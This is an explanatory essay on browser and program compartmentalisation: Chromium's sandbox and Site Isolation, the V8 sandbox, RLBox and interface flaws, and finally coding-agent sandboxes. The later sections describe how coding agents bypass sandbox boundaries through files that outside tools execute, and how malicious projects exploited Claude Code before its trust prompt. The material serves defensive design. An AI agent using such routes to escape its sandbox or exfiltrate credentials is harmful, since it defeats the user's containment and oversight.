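The ranking may be too favourable to the network service. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a policy for the project's programmers, the network process on Windows has no sandbox by default. Anyone relying on that sandbox should check their browser version and operating system.

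### The original division

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) described the first version of this design. Most browsers then ran as a single process, so a flaw in an image decoder could expose everything the user had access to. Chromium moved the code that interprets web content into sandboxed renderers and left the rest in what is now called the browser process.

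Barth and colleagues specified that the design had to prevent an attacker who controlled a renderer from installing persistent malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or reading the files on their disk.

The browser process controls which files a renderer can upload. If a renderer could name any file, an attacker who controlled it could steal the user's tax returns. The browser process therefore displays the file-selection dialog itself and authorises that renderer to upload only the file the user picks. It also directs downloads to one folder and refuses file names that Windows treats specially.

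To estimate how much the division would help, Barth and colleagues took the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. They asked which part of Chromium each one would have been in.

| | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Those that let an attacker run arbitrary code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

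The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious vulnerabilities (about 70%). Of the 11 in the browser process, 8 came from failing to check data before passing it to the operating system. For example, one browser did not properly sanitize a link before asking Windows to open it in another program. Further sandboxing would probably not have helped with these 8, because some part of the browser still has to make the request to the operating system.

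This study, like Biggs and colleagues' re-scoring of Linux vulnerabilities, could not count the flaws that the new design would introduce. Its counts are also uneven, because a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs.

The division also left about 700,000 lines of code to check in the browser process. That was 41% of the total, compared with the 1% assumed in the earlier calculation of how many bugs would remain. Plug-ins such as Flash Player ran outside the sandbox too, with all the user's privileges, because their makers had written them to expect direct access to the computer.

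### The Rule of 2

Chromium's developers keep adding features, so they need a way to decide where new code may run. Under the Rule of 2, a piece of code may have at most two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input. Nearly anything from the internet counts, unless its format is so simple that a programmer can be sure of handling it safely.
- Its programmers wrote it in an unsafe language, meaning one without memory safety, such as C or C++.
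- It runs with high privilege. The browser process qualifies because it can do anything the user can do.

The security team generally refuses a new feature that combines all three. A developer can then move the code into a sandbox, rewrite it in a memory-safe language, or accept input only from a source the browser can verify cryptographically, such as Google's update service. The last option makes that source part of the trusted computing base.

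The rule allocates assurance without asking anyone for a proof. Code in a strong sandbox can be in C++ and contain memory errors, while privileged code that reads a stranger's data has to meet a higher standard. Three cases show how this works:

| Case | Untrustworthy input | Unsafe language | High privilege | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ picture decoder in a renderer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
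| The same decoder in the browser process | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory-safe parser in the browser process | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, a malicious picture may exploit a flaw in the decoder and give an attacker control of the renderer. The attacker still cannot open the user's files unless they find another flaw, either in a more privileged process or in the operating system.

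If the decoder runs in the browser process, a picture that exploits a memory error gives the attacker the user's full privileges at once. The decoder's code is the same as it would be in a renderer, but its developers now need strong evidence that no picture can trigger such an error. Chromium faced this problem with the small icons that websites supply for the browser's own tabs and menus. In the 2008 design, the browser process fetched each icon and sent it to a renderer for decoding. The renderer returned a plain grid of pixels, which the browser process only had to copy to the screen.

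Chromium's parser for JSON, a common text format for structured data, is an example of the third case. The developers replaced a C++ parser with one in Rust, which they consider safe for untrusted data even in the browser process. A malformed file should no longer be able to corrupt memory there. On Android, where starting another process is especially resource-intensive, they have similarly used Java to decode animated images.

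Memory safety prevents only some of the possible failures in the third case. A parser can correctly extract a file name that points outside the intended folder, and a memory-safe language won't prevent the damage if the browser process then opens that file. The rule comes with a warning that values remain untrustworthy after parsing.

They still had good reason to concentrate on memory errors. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. Unchecked requests had caused most of the code-execution flaws that Barth and colleagues assigned to the browser process, but the sample was only 11 flaws, all from other browsers.

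Chromium also makes an exception at the sandbox boundary. The code that unpacks Mojo messages is written in C++ and runs in the browser process, even though an attacker may control the renderers that send those messages. The developers accept this because they need the speed, and they rely on simple message formats and on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. The assurance for some of Chromium's most exposed trusted code therefore comes largely from testing, the weakest of the grades described earlier.

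### Why confining the renderer was not enough

The 2008 design protected the user's computer but did little to keep one website from attacking another. Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one website from reading another's pages or data. The original Chromium relied on the renderer to enforce this policy, so an attacker who took over a renderer could ignore it. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that such an attacker could obtain the user's cookies for every website and all the passwords the browser had saved. Websites often use cookies to recognize users who have already logged in, so an attacker who steals one may be able to use the account without the password.

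A flaw developers found before Chrome's first public test release shows the difference. XML, a format for documents and data, lets a file include material from another address. Chromium's XML parser did not apply the same-origin policy to these addresses, so a hostile page could try to include a file from the user's disk or a page from her bank. The renderer passed on both requests. The browser process refused the request for the file, as designed, but fetched the bank's page because renderers had to be able to request ordinary web addresses.

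The developers could not simply block such requests, since many pages include pictures from other websites. Giving each website its own renderer was also difficult. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) acknowledged that Chrome sometimes put pages from different websites in one process, and that every renderer could access all of the user's cookies.

Suppose the attacker's page contains a frame, a smaller page displayed inside it, that shows the user's webmail. The browser fetches the webmail page with her cookies, so the page includes her messages. If both pages share a renderer, an attacker who exploits the picture decoder can read the messages from the renderer's memory without escaping the sandbox.

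Bernstein described this situation when he said that a browser handling several websites in one process is all trusted code. The sandbox had removed the renderer from the trusted computing base for the user's files, but the renderer remained in the trusted computing base for everything she did on the web. As people moved their mail, documents and banking online, the security requirements for web activity came to matter more.

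### Site Isolation

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe in *Site Isolation* how Chrome came to restrict each renderer process to a single website. They started the work to protect against compromised renderers, and it became more urgent after Spectre showed that a script could read other data in its process without exploiting a browser bug.

Under Site Isolation, the hostile page and the webmail frame run in different renderers, even though the user sees them as one page. Each renderer draws its own part, and a separate process combines the parts so that neither renderer can see what the other has drawn. The browser process delivers any messages between the page and the frame.

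Even with separate processes, a hostile page could still load the user's mail into its own renderer without further protection. Pages may include pictures and scripts from other websites, so the attacker could request the user's inbox as if it were a picture. The inbox would not display, but its contents would be in the memory of the attacker's renderer. Chrome therefore added Cross-Origin Read Blocking, a filter that examines replies before they reach the renderer and withholds those in formats that usually carry private data.

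Many web servers label their files incorrectly, so the filter also checks the beginning of each file to confirm its type. This let it block fewer than 1% of replies, whereas relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% and broken many websites. If the filter can't confirm the type, it lets the file through. Chrome's developers accepted this weaker protection for some data to keep existing websites working.

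Site Isolation involves a similar compromise about what counts as a website. The same-origin policy distinguishes between hosts within one domain, but up to 13.4% of page loads change their origin while running, so Site Isolation groups pages by registered domain instead. If a company runs its webmail and a public forum at different addresses within one domain, the two can still share a renderer.

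The project took five years, and about 350 people added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. The browser process had to keep track of every frame and the website it belonged to, and even searching for a word on a page required collecting results from several renderers. Dividing untrusted code more finely can thus give the trusted code more to do. Reis and colleagues suggest that moving components such as the network service into their own sandboxed processes can offset this.

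### What Site Isolation costs

Reis and colleagues compared two equal-sized groups of Windows users over two weeks in October 2018, one with Site Isolation and one without it:

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Memory for the whole browser, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until page content first appears, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
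| The same after pressing "back" or "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Total memory use rose by 9% to 13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process had less to do. Page loading slowed by at most 2.25%. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting a new renderer while it waits for the network and by keeping a spare one ready. This works less well when a page loads from the browser's cache, which is why the delay is larger after pressing "back".

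Isolation increases memory use by more than the average in some cases. When Reis and colleagues opened a single page that needed ten renderers, with nothing else running, the browser used 89% more memory. Phones have less memory to spare, so Chrome on Android isolates only some websites. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome has isolated all sites on desktop computers since version 67, and sites that users log into on Android since version 77.

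Site Isolation also let developers remove defences against Spectre from Chrome's JavaScript compiler. Those defences had slowed some programs by up to 15%.

In Chrome's records for 2014 to 2018, Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs that let an attacker read another website's pages. Site Isolation stops such bugs by design, apart from its known gaps. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before Site Isolation's launch and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and researchers may have looked elsewhere once such bugs earned them less, but one would expect a fall.

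Attackers could still target data that Site Isolation doesn't separate. Reis and colleagues counted 14 bugs that exposed pictures or media from other websites, and 5 that leaked information about another website through timing. Pictures from elsewhere can also endanger the page that includes them, because the page's own renderer decodes them. If a webmail page displays a picture sent by an attacker, and the picture exploits the decoder, the attacker gains control of a renderer that holds the user's mail. The Rule of 2 allows the decoder to run there. Site Isolation takes each website's renderer out of the trusted computing base for other websites' data, but not for that website's own data.

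Firefox has made a similar change through Project Fission, which Mozilla started in April 2018 (The Hacker News, 2021). Firefox's earlier design used up to eight processes for web content, so anyone with more than eight websites open had at least two of them in the same process.

### Assuming that the renderer is compromised

Separate renderers protect the user only if the browser process checks the requests they send. Suppose an attacker controls the renderer for his own website and uses it to request the cookies for the user's bank, naming the bank as the sender. If the browser process accepted that name without checking it, it would send him the cookies despite the separation.

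Chromium's *Security rules* therefore include the policy "Always assume a compromised renderer". In *The Chromium Chronicle #5*, Ade (2019) extends this to every other process and tells programmers to assume they are all "out to trick you". Programmers who follow this advice are applying Bernstein's test.

Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* describes several ways to build this assumption into the browser process:

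- It records which website each renderer belongs to and checks requests against this record. A working renderer would never ask for another website's passwords, so the browser process can shut down one that does.
- It can give a renderer a connection that works for only one website's cookies. The renderer then has no way even to ask for another's.
- It can work out important facts for itself. When a page asks to know the user's location, the browser process uses its own record of the page's address in the question it puts to her.

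The second method is less error-prone. With the first, a programmer has to remember the check for each new kind of message, and one omission can expose every website's data. The browser process only has to set a connection's restrictions correctly when it creates the connection. seL4 uses capabilities in a similar way.

As of April 2026, Chromium listed some gaps in these defences. A compromised renderer could fake the user's clicks or typing and so open an unlimited number of windows. Android's WebView, which other apps use to display web pages, had no Site Isolation. Websites without their own renderer on Android were also less well protected.

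Chromium deliberately trusts one sandboxed component, the developer tools that programmers use to inspect a page. The tools run in their own renderer, but the browser process does not verify which website they are acting for. Verification would add very little protection, because an attacker who controlled the tools could already use their normal functions to run scripts in any frame of the page and read its cookies. As with Netscape's DNS helper, the sandbox limits what the tools can do to the computer, but their permitted actions keep them in the trusted computing base.

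### The limits of adding more processes

The network service is a harder problem. For years its code ran in the browser process, which Ade says led to some critical vulnerabilities. Moving it to a separate process helps protect the user's files, but a single network service still communicates with every website on the user's behalf. An attacker who exploits it might read or alter the user's traffic with all of them. The service also applies the filter that keeps the user's mail out of a hostile page's renderer, so Site Isolation depends on it.

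In an essay on memory safety, Chromium's developers call the network service "a large, soft target" because it is a big C++ program that interprets very complex data from anyone on the internet. As a remedy, they would like to run a separate network service for each website, but they expect this to need far too many processes. On Android in particular, each additional process makes the system more likely to shut down other apps and tabs to free memory.

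Under the Rule of 2, process overhead has also sometimes forced developers to abandon features, because handling untrustworthy data safely would have required another process. The essay concludes that Chromium is "reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation" and that staying ahead of attackers now takes fewer resources if developers fix bugs at their source.

Of 912 high- or critical-severity bugs in Chromium since 2015, about 70% were memory errors, and half of those came from using memory that the program had already released. The bugs were spread evenly across the code, which is also an assumption in the calculation based on Bernstein's example. Chromium is responding by making C++ safer and using safer languages where it can.

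Chromium's developers still fix bugs in the renderer, because it protects the current website's data and because an attacker who controls it can start looking for a second flaw. They also fix bugs in the browser process, and they can make only a limited number of further divisions. This weakens the argument that sandboxing saves developers effort by letting them leave the sandboxed code alone and work on the rest.

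### A sandbox inside the renderer

V8 is the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. In 2024 V8's developers reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with a memory error in a renderer, and that 60% of these errors were in V8. By then they had spent almost three years building another sandbox around V8's memory, inside the renderer's process.

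Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language would not have solved the problem. To run scripts quickly, V8 compiles them into machine code while the page is open and leaves out checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. The developers give a simplified example in which a function goes through a list and replaces some of its numbers with words. Converting one of the items to a number runs the page's own code, which shortens the list. If the compiler doesn't account for this, the machine code keeps writing past the new end of the list. This is a logic error in the compiler, so it could also occur in a compiler written in Rust.

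About half of the V8 bugs that people had found and exploited affected its compilers. V8 could drop its compilers and use a memory-safe language for everything else, but demanding programs would then run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

The V8 sandbox limits the damage when such mistakes happen. It works much like software fault isolation. V8 keeps the page's JavaScript objects in a one-terabyte region of addresses. An object would normally contain pointers, which are complete memory addresses, and an attacker who changed one could make V8 read or write anywhere in the process. The sandbox replaces each pointer with a 40-bit distance from the start of the region. Since 40 bits can express exactly one terabyte of distances, every possible value leads to an address inside the region. When an object has to refer to something outside the region, it holds only a position in a table that is out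 of the attacker's reach.

This slows typical programs by about 1% or less, partly because converting the distances into addresses takes little computation. *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), a conference talk, presents the design as an alternative to verifying V8's compiler. The compiler can stay too complicated to verify as long as its mistakes cannot spread beyond the sandbox.

Code outside the region must still check what it reads from inside. In another of the developers' examples, a trusted function reads an object's total number of properties and the number stored in the object itself. The second number should never be larger than the first, so the function doesn't compare them. An attacker who can change the object's memory can make the second number larger, and the function then writes beyond the space it has set aside. Nearly all the weaknesses found by 2024 were simple errors of this kind,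 which a memory-safe language or an added check could prevent. The developers therefore hope the sandbox will be easier to defend than V8 itself.

V8's developers said in 2024 that its sandbox was not yet a strong security boundary. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) notes that sandboxes like this one have had surprisingly little security testing despite their wide use. It proposes a testing method that assumes the attacker controls all the memory inside the sandbox. V8 has a testing mode based on the same assumption.

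On a desktop computer, an attacker who has a flaw in V8 and wants the user's files would now typically need two more flaws, one to escape the V8 sandbox and another to escape the renderer. A flaw in the image decoder already puts the attacker outside the V8 sandbox, so that sandbox would not have affected the 40% of exploits that began elsewhere in the renderer. The V8 sandbox also leaves the page's own objects exposed, so it complements Site Isolation but does not replace it.

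### Flaws that attackers have used

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 of them across all kinds of products in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. ITPro's summary of the same data, *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year*, reports that attacks through browsers fell to a historical low in 2025, while attacks on operating systems increased.

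This would fit the view that dividing up browsers has made them harder to attack. But these are only the detected attacks, and attackers may have switched to other products because those were easier to attack, whether or not browsers had improved. More attacks on operating systems would also put browsers at risk, because Chromium's sandbox depends on the kernel.

Codekeeper's *Google Patches Eight Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited Throughout 2025* lists four flaws in V8 and four in graphics code and the sandbox's own protections. Codekeeper is a software company summarising other people's reports, so the breakdown deserves some caution, though V8's share is similar to the 60% that V8's developers reported for earlier years. The list also doesn't show how attackers combined the flaws, so it can't show how often the renderer's sandbox forced them to find a second one. Some attacks may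 use one flaw in V8 and another in the sandbox, while others may need only one because the attacker can get what he wants from the renderer.

AI is now finding flaws in both the sandboxed and the trusted parts of Chrome. Google reports that Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found bugs in V8 and in the graphics code in 2025. In early 2026, Chrome's security team built an agent harness around Google's Gemini model to search more of the browser's code. The bugs it found included a sandbox escape that a compromised renderer could have used.

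Chromium's guidance for security-testing agents describes how to imitate a compromised renderer, so that they can test the browser process without first finding a flaw in V8 or an image decoder. DARPA's red team similarly started inside the camera's virtual machine when it attacked the helicopter. If AI makes the first flaw easy to find, users' protection will depend more on how well the browser process withstands attacks from a compromised renderer.

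## Data that crosses the boundary

A sandbox is useful only if something comes out of it. An image decoder has to return a picture and the researcher's coding agent has to return an estimate, and trusted code outside then acts on what it receives. Even Bernstein's address extractor, which prints a single string, needs a mail server that can safely handle any string. The crossing-data condition can fail in several ways:

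- A malformed value corrupts the receiver's memory.
- The receiver checks a value and finds nothing wrong, but the sandboxed code changes it before the receiver uses it.
- A well-formed value passes every check, but a program outside later treats it as code or configuration and carries out the attacker's instructions.

### Checking a picture's size

Suppose a sandboxed decoder reports that a picture is 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, and that the pixels fill a buffer of 3,200,000 bytes. The sizes are consistent at four bytes per pixel. The viewer, which runs outside the sandbox, reserves some of its own memory and copies the pixels into it.

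An attacker who controls the decoder can return any three numbers:

| Width | Height | Buffer length | What can happen without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 32,000,000 | The viewer reserves 3,200,000 bytes, based on the width and height, then copies ten times as many |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3,200,000 | The viewer reserves 3,200,000 bytes, based on the length, then writes 8,000 rows of 4,000 bytes each |
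| 32,769 | 32,768 | 131,072 | The numbers seem to agree, but the first row alone is too long for the reserved memory |

A simple comparison of the three numbers misses the last case. The picture needs 32,769 × 32,768 × 4 = 4,295,098,368 bytes, but a 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so the result wraps around to 131,072, which matches the reported length. The viewer therefore reserves 131,072 bytes, but the first row takes 131,076.

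The viewer therefore needs to make several checks, in this order:

1. The width and height are each between 1 and some limit, such as 16,384. The largest allowed picture then takes 1,073,741,824 bytes, so the multiplication cannot wrap around.
2. The width times the height times four equals the reported length.
3. The whole buffer is inside the sandbox's memory. If the sandbox has 67,108,864 bytes and the buffer starts at byte 66,000,000, only 1,108,864 bytes are left. Copying 3,200,000 would add about 2 million bytes of the viewer's own memory to the picture, and these might include a password.

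The pixels don't need to be checked, because every combination of bytes is a valid colour. Bernstein noted that controlling the picture gives the attacker nothing new.

### Values that change after the check

These checks are not enough if the three numbers stay in memory that the sandboxed decoder can still change. Developers often share memory between the two sides because copying large amounts of data takes time. An attack could then go as follows:

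1. The viewer reads a height of 800 and confirms that it agrees with the width and the length.
2. Another thread in the sandbox (a second sequence of instructions running at the same time) changes the height to 8,000.
3. The viewer reads the height again to see how many rows to copy, and writes 32,000,000 bytes into space for 3,200,000.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. To prevent it, the viewer should copy the three numbers into its private memory, check the copies, and use only those. If it checked the numbers before copying them, the decoder could change them in between.

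*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from Firefox's JPEG code. A loop compared the current row number with the picture's height, then read the row number again to work out where in memory to put the row. This was harmless while Firefox trusted the JPEG library, but a sandboxed library under an attacker's control could change the number between the two reads and make Firefox write outside the picture's memory. Making one private copy of the row number would fix this loop. But elsewhere Firefox read and wrote such values many times in different functions, and the developers found that tracking private copies quickly became unmanageable.

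Sending a complete message avoids the problem, because the sender can't change the receiver's copy. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research works and 61 widely used systems, found that designs for dividing programs used to rely on messages. Newer designs tend to share memory because that requires fewer changes to existing code, but the review warns that sharing memory makes the result less secure.

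### How RLBox finds the missing checks

Firefox uses dozens of outside libraries to decode images, sound, video and fonts. An attacker who exploits one of them takes over the renderer process. Narayan and colleagues wanted to put each library in its own small sandbox inside that process, but Firefox's programmers had written the surrounding code assuming the libraries were trustworthy. The team made a lot of mistakes when they began adding checks by hand, and found many of them only after building a tool called RLBox.

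RLBox is a C++ library that marks every value from a sandbox as "tainted". The mark is part of the value's type, which the compiler uses to check which operations are allowed. A tainted number takes up the same memory as an ordinary one, but the compiler rejects it where the program needs an ordinary number.

In the picture example, the viewer can multiply a tainted width by four, and the result is also tainted. If the programmer uses a tainted height to decide when to stop copying, the program won't compile until the programmer supplies a short function that checks the height and returns it as an ordinary number. If the height is in shared memory, the programmer must use a version of this check that copies the height first. For values the code reads in many places, RLBox can keep a private copy and confirm at each use that the original has not changed.

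RLBox automatically checks that every pointer from a sandbox points to that sandbox's own memory. It also stops programmers from accidentally passing pointers to Firefox's memory into the sandbox, because an attacker could use them to locate targets.

Sandboxed libraries also need to call some Firefox functions, for example to ask for more of a picture that is still downloading. An attacker could call one of these functions at an unexpected moment, such as before Firefox has prepared the data the function uses. RLBox requires programmers to register each function that a library may call, and lets them withdraw permission when the library no longer needs it.

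RLBox can't verify that the programmer's checks are correct. Narayan and colleagues assume they are, and give two ways to write one for the JPEG loop. The first checks where Firefox is about to write. In a picture of 1,000 by 800 pixels, each row takes 4,000 bytes, so a row must start between byte 0 and byte 3,196,000 of the reserved memory. The second checks that the row number is no larger than the picture's height, as the library's documentation specifies. The first check directly prevents the harmful write, while the second relies on the rest of Firefox's JPEG code working correctly whenever the library behaves as documented.

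RLBox also has a function that removes the taint without any check. Programmers need it while converting old code and can safely use it for pixels, but a reviewer has to examine every use.

### What RLBox cost in Firefox

Narayan and colleagues converted the code around six libraries to use RLBox. Each library took a little over two days on average. RLBox found 100 places that needed a check, which the programmers covered with 35 checking functions. These averaged two to four lines each and totaled roughly 110 lines. Writing them was the hardest part because it required understanding what each library's values meant. The surrounding code grew from 3,050 lines to 4,192.

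The team then tested Firefox on 11 websites. With software fault isolation, pages took 3% longer to load and peak memory use rose by 25%. With separate processes, pages took 13% longer to load and peak memory use rose by 18%. Firefox can remove a sandbox once it has decoded the content, so the additional memory is needed only briefly. The results for separate processes depended on careful tuning. With a simpler way of passing control between processes, pages took 167% longer to load.

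Firefox first used RLBox in a public release in 2020, to sandbox libGraphite, a font library that few websites need. The sandbox used WebAssembly, which made the library take 85% longer in a test that repeatedly redrew text. Narayan and colleagues did not expect users to notice, because pages spend much more time waiting for the network and large media files. Given this overhead, the page-loading results might still have been worse with the WebAssembly tools of the time.

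### Interface flaws in divided programs

Other projects for dividing programs have often paid less attention to the data that crosses the new boundaries. To measure the consequences, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues built a testing tool called ConfFuzz, described in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022). ConfFuzz runs an ordinary program and alters the data passing through a place where developers might put a boundary, such as the functions of an image library. An attacker in control of one side could alter the data in the same way. Another tool checks for memory errors on the other side.

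The team tested 39 such boundaries in 25 popular applications and found 629 distinct flaws. Of these, 379 came from the 31 tests in which the attacker controlled a sandboxed component and tried to harm the program around it. The other 250 were in components that guard something valuable, such as encryption keys, from the rest of the program. More than three-quarters of the boundaries had at least one flaw that let the attacker write to the other side's memory. In about two-thirds of these flaws, the attacker could choose which address to write to.

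One of the flaws was in ImageMagick, an image conversion program. An earlier research project had proposed putting one of its libraries, libghostscript, in a separate process. ImageMagick gives this library a function for reporting messages, which copies data to whatever address the library supplies, using whatever length it supplies. An attacker who controlled the sandboxed library could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, so isolating the library would have achieved very little.

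The experiments are best read as a measure of the work that remains after developers isolate part of an existing program. They do not show that products with sandboxes contain 629 exploitable holes. Most of the programs were undivided, and their developers had no reason to defend one part from another. ConfFuzz counts distinct errors without showing that an attacker could use each one. It also missed some flaws, because it did not look for check-then-use errors or leaks of private data, and it tested only a small share of the functions in some interfaces.

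ConfFuzz found a flaw in one boundary already in use. Nginx, a popular web server, handles requests in worker processes managed by a more privileged master process. A compromised worker could corrupt a shared lock and then crash, causing the master to write to the wrong place in memory when it tried to release the lock. The flaw was about ten years old. It was hard to exploit because the master would change only bytes that matched the worker's process ID.

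### Why the number of functions is a poor guide

The team found almost no correlation between the number of functions in an interface and the number of flaws. One interface of the Apache web server, for a module that displays formatted text, had a single function and 71 flaws. Apache passes this module a description of the current web request with more than 75 fields. Most of these are pointers, many of them to other complicated parts of the server. An attacker can alter any of this information, and Apache's programmers would find it very hard to check it all.

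The module uses a library to convert the text. Testing the boundary around this library instead of the module found less than a fifth as many flaws, although the library's interface had more functions. The library receives only the text it needs to convert, so the attacker has much less to corrupt.

Three of the 31 sandbox tests found no flaws. In all three, data went only into the sandboxed library, so the library had no way to influence the program outside. One tested a program that sent log entries to a library and used nothing that came back, and the other two tested the part of an XML library that writes files. An image decoder has to return data, but its programmers can get part of the benefit by limiting that data to a few numbers and the pixels.

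Checking data where it first arrives is not always enough. Curl, a program for transferring files, uses one library to interpret web traffic and another to encrypt it. When ConfFuzz corrupted a value from the first library, which was sandboxed, curl passed it on unchanged and the encryption library crashed. A reviewer might have missed this risk because the encryption library exchanged data only with curl. Checking the value in curl may not prevent the crash, since curl's programmers may not know which values the encryption library can safely accept. In about a third of the sandbox tests, the attacker could crash more than one component.

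The ConfFuzz team recommends that the trusted side copy all incoming data and check it before doing anything else. Even an error code can be dangerous if the receiver acts on it too early. In Nginx, a module could corrupt the server's settings and then report an error, which made Nginx switch to code that used the corrupted settings. The trusted side should also reserve the memory for any results, so that it knows how much will fit. Following these rules often requires programmers to redesign the interface, which the team considers necessary for reliable protection.

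In the 2024 review, Lefeuvre and colleagues found that most systems for dividing programs still leave interface safety to others. They call this approach a widespread misconception, because a system that identifies the boundaries can help enforce the checks, as RLBox does. Many interface flaws create confused deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own authority on their behalf. An attacker could do this with ImageMagick's message function.

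The review also found that automated tools are worse at preventing confused deputies and leaks, because they divide a program by following how data moves through it, without accounting for what the data means. Dividing a program into smaller pieces can make the problem worse, because the new boundaries often separate internal functions that exchange complicated data.

### Output that becomes code

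Checking a value's format doesn't help if the value is a program. Firefox uses the zlib library to decompress web pages, including their scripts. An attacker who controls zlib can return a different but valid script, and Firefox will run it. Checking the script's length or syntax can't show whether the website sent it.

Narayan and colleagues dealt with this by using separate sandboxes for different libraries, sources and kinds of content, which limits whose data each sandbox handles. If a hostile website's compressed page takes over zlib, the attacker can replace that website's script, which he already controlled. If the same sandbox also decompressed the user's webmail, he could replace the webmail's script and read the user's messages. Bernstein's test therefore gives different results for the two designs, although the interface is the same.

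Coding agents make this problem much more common because their normal output is files that other programs interpret. Suppose the researcher's agent runs in a sandbox that lets it change only her project folder. She later opens the folder in an ordinary editor, compiles the project and records the changes with a version-control program, all outside the sandbox. Some files in the folder specify commands that these programs run. If the agent has changed one of these files, its commands may run with all her privileges, even though the agent never wrote outside the folder.

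Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reproduced boundary bypasses in four coding agents (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In almost all of them, the agent only wrote something that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran, loaded, scanned or treated as safe.

The agent harness itself can also act on a file too early. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before working on it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes two flaws, both since patched, that a malicious project could exploit before the user answered. One let the project run code, and the other let it send out data, including the keys that give access to Anthropic's models. Rashidi compares the first flaw to a check-then-use error, but here the use came before the check, so the user's decision could not protect her.

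Developers can reduce the risk from an agent's files by running the editor's extensions and the build tools inside the sandbox too, so that any commands in the files run with only the sandbox's limited access. They can also prevent the agent from changing files that programs outside the sandbox treat as instructions. This requires a complete list of such files, and installing a new editor extension may add files to that list.

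A person can also review the changes before any outside program reads them. The reviewer must check a fixed copy of the files, and the outside programs must use that same copy. Otherwise, a process the agent left running could change a file after the researcher approved it, just as the decoder changed the picture's height. Rashidi describes a proposed file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots, so users can see the effects and undo them. But a reviewer who understands the code may still not know what every outside program will do with it.

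### How much code needs assurance

Checking the data that crosses the boundary added roughly 110 lines of code for Firefox's six libraries. Someone also has to review the rest of the 1,142 added lines, mainly to make sure nobody removed a taint without good reason. RLBox is also trusted code, and its production version has fewer than 3,000 lines. This is a manageable amount of code, and developers can reuse RLBox for other libraries without reviewing it all again.

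The researcher could keep the amount even smaller if she needed only an estimate and its standard error from the statistics package. A program outside the sandbox would copy the two numbers, check that both are finite and that the standard error is not negative, and display them. These few lines of code would protect her computer from anything the package returned, although the estimate might still be wrong.

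If she takes the whole project folder instead, the trusted code includes every program outside the sandbox that interprets a file the agent could have changed. These programs may include the editor and its extensions, the build tools and the version-control program, most of which were not designed to withstand malicious project files. She can avoid trusting most of this code by keeping those programs inside the sandbox and taking out only the finished table of results, as plain numbers in a fixed format.

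## AI agents: what is placed inside the sandbox

The parts of an agent that a user puts inside the sandbox determine how much code she has to trust when she runs it. Chromium's developers make this decision for the browser's users, but people who use coding agents often have to make it themselves.

### The parts of an agent

Five parts of a coding agent's setup matter for security:

- The model server runs the AI model, usually on the provider's computers.
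- The harness usually runs on the user's computer.
- The tool runner is the part of the harness that starts the programs the model requests.
- The workspace is the folder that holds the project.
- The credentials are passwords, keys and tokens, including the login that the harness uses with the model server.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to a kernel and the tools to system calls. The paper studies general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw, which can handle a user's email and calendar, but coding agents run in a similar loop. Hardware protects an operating system's kernel from the programs it controls. Many of these assistants have no equivalent protection, because their harness, tools and stored memory all run with the same privileges.

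Suppose the researcher asks her agent how a rise in the minimum wage affected employment:

1. The harness sends her question and a list of available tools to the model server, using her login.
2. The model requests the data file. The harness opens it with its own file tool and sends the contents to the model server.
3. The model requests a command to install the statistics package. The tool runner starts the command, which runs the package's installation script.
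4. The model writes an analysis program, and the harness saves it in the workspace.
5. The model requests a command to run the program. The tool runner starts it, and the harness sends the output to the model, which may revise the program and try again.
6. The model requests a command to upload the project to a code-hosting service, which requires another credential.

She could put the commands in steps 3, 5 and 6 in a sandbox and leave the harness outside. Or she could put the harness, the commands and the workspace together in one sandbox, separate from the rest of her laptop.

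Neither boundary keeps the wage data from the model's provider. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sends the provider the user's prompts and the files it reads, with or without a sandbox. Unless the researcher runs the model herself, the provider is therefore part of the trusted computing base for her data's confidentiality.

### Two layouts

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the harness's own file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. According to Anthropic, the sandbox also doesn't cover hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set points) or local MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent more tools).

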